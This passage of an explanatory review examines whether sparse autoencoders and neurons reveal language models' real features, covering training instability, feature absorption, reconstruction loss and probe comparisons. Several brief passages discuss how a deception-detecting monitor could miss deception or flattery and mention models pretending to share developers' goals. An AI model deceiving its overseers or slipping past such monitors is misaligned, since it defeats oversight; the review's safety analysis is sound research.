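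The researchers claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs find more than this in trained models. They point out that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, so an SAE might be describing that structure correctly. Experiments like the one with Dallas and Texas avoid the problem because they work by changing a correct answer, and a random network doesn't give one.

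### The same SAE, trained twice

If SAEs find the model's own features, two SAEs trained in the same way should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order for both, and only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximize average similarity.

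Only 42% of the latents had a counterpart in the other SAE with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. The share was 30% for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

Many of the unmatched latents were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The closest match the algorithm found in the other SAE responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the other SAE would have had no sign that the citation latent was missing.

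Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared. The average latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the others), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Pythia, because the GPT-2 dictionaries had half as many latents and the comparison used only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose had found more overlap between smaller dictionaries.

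Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. Unstable latents were also more likely to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. When the team repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, though automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stability is therefore better evidence than readability that SAEs pick up something GPT-2 learned in training.

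Stability also depends on the kind of SAE. With about 60 active latents per token, 81% of the latents in an ordinary ReLU SAE were stable, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE. But the ReLU SAE reproduced only 83% of the variation, while the TopK SAE reproduced 89%. Researchers had adopted TopK largely for its better reconstructions. This supports the selection claim a little, because reconstruction, which is easy to measure, improved while the latents became less reproducible.

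About 8% of TopK latents remained unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens. A latent that appears in every run could still be wrong, because all the runs might share the same error.

### Einstein in pieces

Dictionary size is another arbitrary choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and impossible to split further. They compared eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

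Researchers moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured how the reconstruction error changed. Some latents reduced the error, so the smaller SAE must have missed the information they carried. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. Other latents increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured, often in a more specific form.

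Larger SAEs also combine separate concepts into single latents. If a model stores three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to represent them, but a blue square activates two. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the model keeps colour and shape separate.

*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* looks for latents that combine several concepts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. According to the paper, such combinations are expected because Einstein is always German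 and always a physicist, so the sparsest solution is one latent that includes these properties.

The Einstein latent may not be a mistake. The parts explained only about 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so they may leave out something about Einstein, and the model may use both the whole and the parts. But the result is evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE will find the one correct list of concepts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such a list exists and suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

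### Why "starts with S" misses "short"

Feature absorption, as when an animal latent stays silent on cats, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model has a direction [1, 0] for "starts with S" and a direction [0, 1] for the word "short". Its activation is [1, 0] for "sun" and [1, 1] for "short", because "short" has both properties. An SAE can reproduce the second activation in two ways:

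$$[1,1]=1\cdot[1,0]+1\cdot[0,1]\qquad\text{or}\qquad[1,1]=1.41\cdot[0.71,\,0.71]$$

Both reconstructions are perfect. The first uses two latents and has a penalty of 2λ. The second uses one merged latent and has a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favors it. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but using the merged latent leaves room for another latent to be active.

The saving requires the "starts with S" latent not to activate on "short", which is easily achieved with the right encoder weights. If the weights are [1, −1], the latent's activation is 1 for "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The latent will look like a clean detector for words that start with S, with no sign that "short" is an exception.

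The SAE can merge these features without worsening its reconstruction only because the word "short" always starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but did not merge the two features that were still independent.

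The team found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One Gemma Scope SAE had a latent that responded to most tokens starting with S but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" had a component along the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much in that direction. Switching this latent off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off had little effect, so the first-letter information was in the activation but was represented by the "short" latent instead of the main one.

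Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Spelling is a convenient test because the right answer is known, but the same reasoning applies to any general concept with common special cases. For example, a latent for deception might not fire on flattery if flattery had its own latent. A monitor that watched only the deception latent would then miss flattery without any warning.

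Smaller dictionaries don't avoid the problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an SAE with only one latent for two such features. The latent points mostly along the general feature but mixes in about a quarter as much of the specific one. A larger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the specific feature appears only with the general one, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent active more often.

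An SAE can also lose the specific concepts instead of the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when this becomes cheaper for a family such as fruit, with *k* members active at once. If α is the size of what distinguishes each member from the family's shared direction, the switch comes at

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

With two active members and α = 0.5, this gives λ = 0.5. Above that, keeping only "fruit" gives the SAE a lower loss. The threshold is proportional to the square of α, so concepts that differ only slightly are the first to disappear as λ increases.

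Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example of absorption from a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and girls' names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. When the dictionaries are nested, training rewards this much less. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction, and their performance on other tests often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

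That is real progress on one fault, and the paper argues that other faults may be easier to fix than people thought. But it doesn't amount to recovery, since the Matryoshka SAE was one of the three that found under a tenth of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Some of the other evidence for these SAEs is weaker than it looked, because it comes from SAEBench, the standard set of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concludes that two of its measures should not be used, including one on which Matryoshka SAEs had done well, and that the rest are noisier than researchers assumed.

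### How much of the model is missing?

In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, a critic said the best reported result was OpenAI's for GPT-4, where replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions made it perform like a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The critic guessed that for most SAEs the figure was between a hundredth and a tenth, or even less. This was a rough estimate based on published scaling curves, and many papers didn't report enough to convert their results into compute.

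Those papers often reported that their SAEs preserved more than 90% of a model's performance. Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 3 with the SAE in place, and would rise to 13 if zeros replaced the activations. The SAE adds 1 to the loss and zeros would add 11, so by the usual measure the SAE preserves 1 − 1/11, or 91%, of the performance. But language models improve slowly as developers add computing power. If every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%, then a rise in loss from 2 to 2.22 is equivalent to losing nine tenths of the compute, and a rise to 3 is equivalent to undoing almost four tenfold increases.

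Another participant agreed that the problem was real and easy to overlook, but guessed that SAEs could still be useful. That may be right for discovering a few things about a model. SAEs may be less useful for explaining everything a model can do, because the abilities that distinguish GPT-4 from a much weaker model may be in the part that the SAE loses. Tracing a computation through several layers also requires several SAEs, and their errors can add up.

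The problem persists. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used the GPT-4 figure to illustrate it, and proposed adjusting the language model to suit the SAE. This can lower the loss, but the latents then describe a slightly different model. In the 2026 experiments, good SAEs reproduced about 85% of the variation in Gemma 2 2B's activations and 90% in GPT-2's. Both models are small, and neither percentage translates directly into computing power.

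Larger dictionaries may not be enough to eliminate SAEs' reconstruction error. According to *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders*, larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. Part of the error also seems to contain fewer unlearned features than the rest, so it may be different in kind. This could be because some of what a model stores doesn't consist of separate directions.

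### Circles and curves

The toy network that does clock arithmetic places numbers around circles, and language models may do the same with days of the week. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents together arranged the weekday names in a cycle.

If Monday is at [1, 0] and each day is a seventh of a turn after the last, Tuesday is at about [0.62, 0.78]. An SAE could describe the circle with four latents that point right, up, left and down, but Tuesday would then activate two of them, with a penalty of 1.41λ. With seven latents, one for each day, the penalty would be only λ, so training favours using seven.

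These latents would be readable, but a list of them wouldn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. A model that works out "three days after Tuesday" by moving around the circle depends on this order. That order is still present in the angles between the decoder directions, but a researcher has to study the latents as a group to see it.

Some quantities lack the natural steps that days have. For example, a model that has to break lines of text at a certain width might track the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve. An SAE could cover this curve with ten latents or fifty, and could centre the first on five characters or eight. None of these options would be more correct than the others, so we would expect the latents to differ between SAEs.

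This could explain part of the disagreement between training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found the plane itself. The team saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, where unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same region of the activation space, but the SAEs had often divided that region differently. They say this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

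### What a partial map is good for

agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, makes the case for continuing, while admitting that SAEs had been no help in the author's own research. One of the arguments is that the results on random networks mostly show how bad automated descriptions still are. Better language models will write more specific ones.

This is a fair reply to the tests on random networks, and it partly answers the absorption problem, since "starts with S, except in 'short'" would accurately describe the latent in Gemma. But a better description wouldn't make that latent the feature that the model uses. The reply also doesn't address the results on artificial data or unstable latents, because those tests compared directions and didn't use descriptions.

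Defenders can also point to better designs, such as Matryoshka SAEs and the dictionaries Gerasimov and colleagues built from the latents that reappeared most often across many runs. After a little more training, these dictionaries reproduced activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. agarriga suggests that SAEs might improve a lot once researchers have a better theory of how models store concepts. That may be so, but it implies that the theory from the toy models is incomplete.

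The best reply is that an incomplete set of latents can still guide a search, especially if the method shows where it is incomplete. Attribution graphs do this with error nodes, which let a researcher see when the latents aren't enough to explain an answer. Using latents this way is sensible for a question about a single prompt.

Good reconstructions and readable latents don't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features, even in artificial data designed to fit the theory. This problem arises earlier than the one critics usually raise, which is that methods working on today's models will fail on dangerous ones. The transfer claim is therefore right that success on these measures doesn't transfer by itself. In GPT-2, though, about half the latents came back in nearly every run, and most of this stability vanished when the network was random. This evidence doesn't fit the stronger conclusion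 that SAEs learn nothing real about a model.

The tests most weaken the case for enumerative safety, which treats a model as safe if a list of its features contains no dangerous ones. If a latent for deception activates, a researcher can investigate by other means. But the latent may stay inactive even while the model is deceiving someone, either because another latent has absorbed that kind of deception or because it was too rare for the SAE to learn.

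## Are real networks in superposition? The dispute of 2026

Researchers began training SAEs on language models because they thought neurons were too tangled to read. Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. On this view, superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples, and there is much less reason to train a second network to untangle the first.

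Nick Cammarata helped produce those examples. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, and in 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit used to introduce the idea of superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. This is a reason to want outside tests of his figures, though it doesn't make him wrong.

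### Cats, cars and dogs

The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts was the best-known example of polysemanticity. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both. Olah and colleagues had considered and rejected the idea of a shared property in 2020. If the V-shape explanation is right, a bare V should excite the neuron, and a cat's face without one should not.

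Even if the prediction holds, "V shape" doesn't distinguish a cat from a car. A later layer has to combine this neuron with others to tell the two apart, and a researcher has to trace how they combine.

The circuit that seemed to store "car" in dog neurons matters more for superposition. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network recovers "car" from them. If so, the circuit is not evidence that the network stored "car" there. He considers it a case of ordinary generalisation and composition. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

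Cammarata also returned to the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons had made sense. He blames the network's architecture, and says weak interpretability tools made the problem worse. When he trained a version with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, but these didn't pack unrelated things together. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

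This is a different answer to the question behind the toy models, which was what a network does when it runs out of room. Elhage and colleagues' networks could drop features or overlap them but had little opportunity to merge related ones, because the features were made-up numbers, mostly independent of each other. There was no "vehicle" for "car" and "truck" to merge into. When the researchers made features occur together, a network short of room sometimes stored only their sum, which looks a lot like a coarser concept.

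### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Some neurons in language models still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these cases by "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

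This explanation could easily become too flexible, because an imaginative reader can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps. Watching a neuron during training, as Cammarata did, is a good check, because the offshoots have to appear in a sensible order. Predicting the next offshoot before it appears would be an even better one. Researchers could also mix up the texts that activate different neurons and see how often people still find a connection.

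In what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain another 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

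A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons with a plain ReLU are never negative, but most recent models multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream, *g* and *u*:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and in that case

$$a\approx gu=\tfrac14\left[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\right]$$

The neuron is therefore strongly positive when the stream points along the sum of the two weight vectors, and strongly negative when it points along their difference. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treat each neuron as two separate units because these two directions are roughly perpendicular. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the stream, and a negative one subtracts it.

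Counting poles is reasonable, but it makes the comparison with 2023 less direct. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons have two jobs, one for each pole. The model, the tools and the standard for "one job" also changed between the two studies. Cammarata says the exact share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. The rise from 1.7% is too large to come from a few lenient judgements, but the 90% figure does not measure how much of Qwen we understand.

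### Throwing away nine neurons in ten

The more technical evidence came in November from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. When the team kept the 320 strongest for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

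If ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 10%, as in the rough rule used above for SAEs, a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to losing a little under half of the training compute. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 lost the equivalent of nine tenths. But the comparison is biased in favor of the neurons, because the SAE replaced the activations it was trained on, while Tigges and colleagues changed only what the experts added to the stream. They also did not change a "shared expert" that is active for every token.

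The team then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test. The description "law" would pass for a neuron that activates on one kind of legal clause, because random text is rarely about law.

In another, harder test, the team removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description. This achieved 73% of the possible recovery in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its highest and lowest 3% of activations, which are also the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues still concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second use for tornadoes.

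Their sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons.

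| Models | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. An explanation of a single token that included them all would be too long for anyone to read. Clean neurons may therefore not be enough to make a whole model easy to understand.

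It is weaker evidence against Cammarata's main claim, that each neuron has a describable job. A larger model may need more neurons because it does more with each token, and in all four families the number needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% figure.

The same tests cast doubt on how typical Goodfire's model is. With the shared expert included, it kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered this to 12%. Experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only legal text, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Whether this also happens in Goodfire's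 model is unknown, because its router depends much less on which token it is sorting.

The choice of texts matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also asks that a description tell us more about the model's behaviour than we could learn by reading the prompt. These demands are sensible because safety researchers mostly care about what a model does in situations that nobody anticipated.

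### Neurons in disguise

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have compared neurons with the learned dictionaries that replaced them. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* that Arora and colleagues (2026) built circuits for subject–verb agreement directly from MLP neurons. These circuits were about as small as circuits built from SAE latents and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

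Shabalin and Piotrowski may have found part of the reason. They examined 13 open transcoders, SAE-like tools that imitate an MLP layer, and compared each latent's input and output directions with those of single neurons. Many latents closely matched one neuron in both. These copies were a minority of each dictionary, but they were active more than ten times as often as other latents. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activations.

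The copies were also far more reproducible. In a dictionary of a million latents, about 11,500 were copies of neurons, and 91% of these had a close match in a second training run, compared with only about 1% of the other latents. This fits the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in SAEs, and suggests that the reproducible latents in a transcoder are often copies of neurons the model already had. But about half of the latents that recurred were not copies.

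Transcoders still did some things better. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent responded to its phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. When they sampled weak activations as well as strong ones, the neurons became harder to interpret than the latents. In early layers, almost no latents were copies of neurons, perhaps because the neurons there are more polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues had noticed something similar in the first MLP layer in 2022.

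How interpretable a neuron looks can depend on whether we judge it by its inputs or its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

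"Adds John" is a good description for explaining how Llama completes a sentence, but a poor one for a monitor that looks for hacking, because the monitor would flag text about Bible study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both their inputs and outputs, and tested them on practical tasks like this. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

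Neurons often work in groups, so studying them one at a time is misleading. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, searched for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter for the same predictions. One group of six makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The six layers involved contain 86,016 neurons, but keeping only these six neurons, plus four that are important almost everywhere, left most predictions nearly unchanged. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, because the others did the same job.

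The method found thousands of groups like this. Yet groups of up to 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on only 3.3%. So even with 90% of the parts described, much of what they do together remains unexplained. Shilov and colleagues think some of the remaining computation may not use small sets of neurons, though their search also misses groups.

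### Clean neurons, crowded stream

Both sides could be right about different parts of the network. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons, and the residual stream can be in superposition even if every neuron has a single meaning.

Suppose one neuron detects only cats, another only money and a third only rain. They write to a two-dimensional stream in directions 120° apart. The stream is in superposition because it holds more features than it has dimensions. A neuron in the next layer that reads along the cat direction gets 1 from "cat" and −½ from each of the others. The ReLU removes the negative values, so this neuron also responds only to cats.

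The main toy model works this way. Its compressed layer, *h* = *Wx*, has no ReLU, so it resembles the residual stream much more than a layer of neurons. The ReLU comes at the output, where each unit represents one feature. Polysemantic neurons appeared in a different experiment, on absolute values. Cammarata's findings challenge that experiment's relevance but barely affect the main model's.

They may even support it. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which all write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 neurons per dimension. If most of these neurons have distinct jobs, the stream has to carry far more meanings than it has dimensions. The argument would fail if the neurons' outputs were mostly combinations of a few thousand basic concepts, and nobody has ruled this out.

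In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) designed a small language model to have clean neurons and a crowded stream, and trained it on children's stories. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest stay active for each token, and they write to a stream of 256 dimensions. Automated descriptions of its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. For one prompt about a hungry boy, eleven neurons were enough to predict that he was looking for something to "eat".

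Because the right answer is known, the model can also be used to test SAEs on real language. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP layer, with the correct number of latents and the correct number active. They then matched each neuron's output vector to the closest latent. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. The transcoder has an advantage because it receives the layer's input, while the SAE receives only the summed output. The SAE clearly learned something about the neurons, but it didn't recover them well, even under favourable conditions.

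The ordinary models in the same study fit Cammarata's view poorly. Their neurons were hard to describe, and giving them as many neurons as the sparse model raised the score only to 0.667. When the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This shows that an MLP layer can mix many jobs in one neuron when it has to reproduce a larger layer, but not that large models do so when they aren't trained to imitate another layer. The automated descriptions also came from GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by 2026 standards.

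The mathematics of the toy models therefore seems right, and they probably describe the residual stream correctly, but researchers were too quick to apply them to MLP neurons in large models. The toy models may still apply to neurons in early layers and small models. The case for SAEs thus depends on where they are trained. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the activations of an MLP layer, where reading the neurons is now a serious alternative, at least in large models. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special meaning, so some tool other than reading them is still necessary.

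That tool may not be an SAE. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already. For the residual stream, he expects researchers to use methods that look for groups of related directions, since a vision model represents even a rabbit in several dimensions, with its ears in one place and its face in another.

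### Leaving the light

If Cammarata is right, the streetlight effect describes this history partly backwards. Neurons were the obvious place to look, and researchers could study them without training anything. On this account, they misread a few examples, concluded that what they were looking for wasn't there, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are expensive to train.

This weakens the selection claim as an explanation of why the program began. People looking for the easiest problem would have kept reading neurons rather than train dictionaries with millions of entries. The researchers switched because of a theory, and because the best measurement in 2023 found almost nothing readable in neurons. But the theory was also convenient, because it gave them a reconstruction error to reduce and made poor results on neurons look like confirmation. That left little reason to ask whether the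 tools for reading neurons were at fault.

Supporters of the displacement claim can now point to a specific alternative that people with the same skills could have pursued. How much was lost depends on whether those people would have succeeded. The recent studies use AI agents that read thousands of passages and run their own experiments, and no such agents existed in 2023. Without agents, a language-model team that had stayed with neurons in 2023 might have spent three years describing them badly. Better work on image models was possible much earlier, since Cammarata needed only known architectural improvements to make InceptionV1's last layer readable.

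## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

It is hard to tell whether latents match a model's own features, but anyone can check whether SAEs help with a practical task. By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into SAEs, including the Gemma Scope collection, and wanted to know whether to continue. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with hard problems, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals, they should already do something useful that simpler methods can't.

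To test this, the team needed a downstream task, meaning one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. A win for the SAEs would have encouraged the team, and so would a close second place if the SAEs worked in a clearly different way from the baseline.

The reasoning isn't conclusive, since some things, like bridges, are useless until they're finished. But at least one defender of SAEs accepted it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who argued with the team about its results, thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

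### Harmful intent in Gemma

The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests because companies want such detectors, success is easy to measure, and the researchers thought SAEs might have an advantage. A linear probe can give some weight to every number in an activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training data. If the harmful examples were shorter than the harmless ones, the probe might partly learn to measure length. A probe that can use only a few latents, such as ones for violence or danger, is less able to learn such patterns, so the team expected it to be more accurate on unfamiliar data.

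The researchers combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made some harmful requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained, so a detector that just looked for alarming words would fail on them. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The out-of-distribution test used another 3,850 examples from different collections, including jailbreaks deliberately kept out of the training data.

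They recorded activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation data, and 0.999 out of distribution.

Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so the team retrained them on chats, but this closed only about half the gap. Small groups of latents did better: five came close to the linear probe, and about 20 could fit the training data. These groups were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

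The reconstruction error seems to explain part of this. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score dropped by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 out of distribution. A drop of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, instead of one in 1,000. Someone who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the SAE lost almost nothing important.

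### Four explanations and a question mark

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few concepts, in which case the linear probe succeeds by combining many. The SAE may have learned distorted versions of the relevant concepts, as in feature absorption, or missed some of them. Or it may have latents for misleading patterns as well as for real signs of harm, so a probe limited to a few latents may pick the wrong ones.

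They suspect a mixture of these explanations. It matters which one dominates, because better training could repair distorted or missing concepts, but no SAE could find a compact concept of harmful intent that the model doesn't have. The experiment can't separate these cases. It also turned out to be too easy for an SAE to do better than tie, since nothing can noticeably improve on 0.999.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other differences before the final comparison, and they admit that this helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts, so the SAE deserves some credit for the probe's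 score. An SAE from a different model than the one being monitored can also expose such flaws, because they are in the data.

Even this benefit may not require an SAE. Another team found a similar flaw by running an ordinary linear probe over a lot of text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

### 113 datasets

That team had run a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), using 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether ChatGPT wrote a text. They compared two sets of methods: five ordinary ones, including a linear probe and a small neural network, and the same five plus probes on SAE latents. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score from each set and measured only that method on the test data. Researchers who instead try dozens of SAEs and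 report the best test score, a common mistake, will find some winners by luck.

With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Yet adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, and mislabelled up to half the training examples. On average, SAEs did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions.

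They also tested SAEs out of distribution on eight tasks, and the ordinary probe often generalised better. One task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the sentences, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Nothing in its automated description, "mentions of living rooms", indicated that it would miss the French phrase.

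One exception involved CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of these sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the models considerably more often than the linear probe did, presumably because the probe had learned from the faulty labels. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. The linear probe could also be used to find mislabelled sentences.

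### Anthropic's mildly positive result

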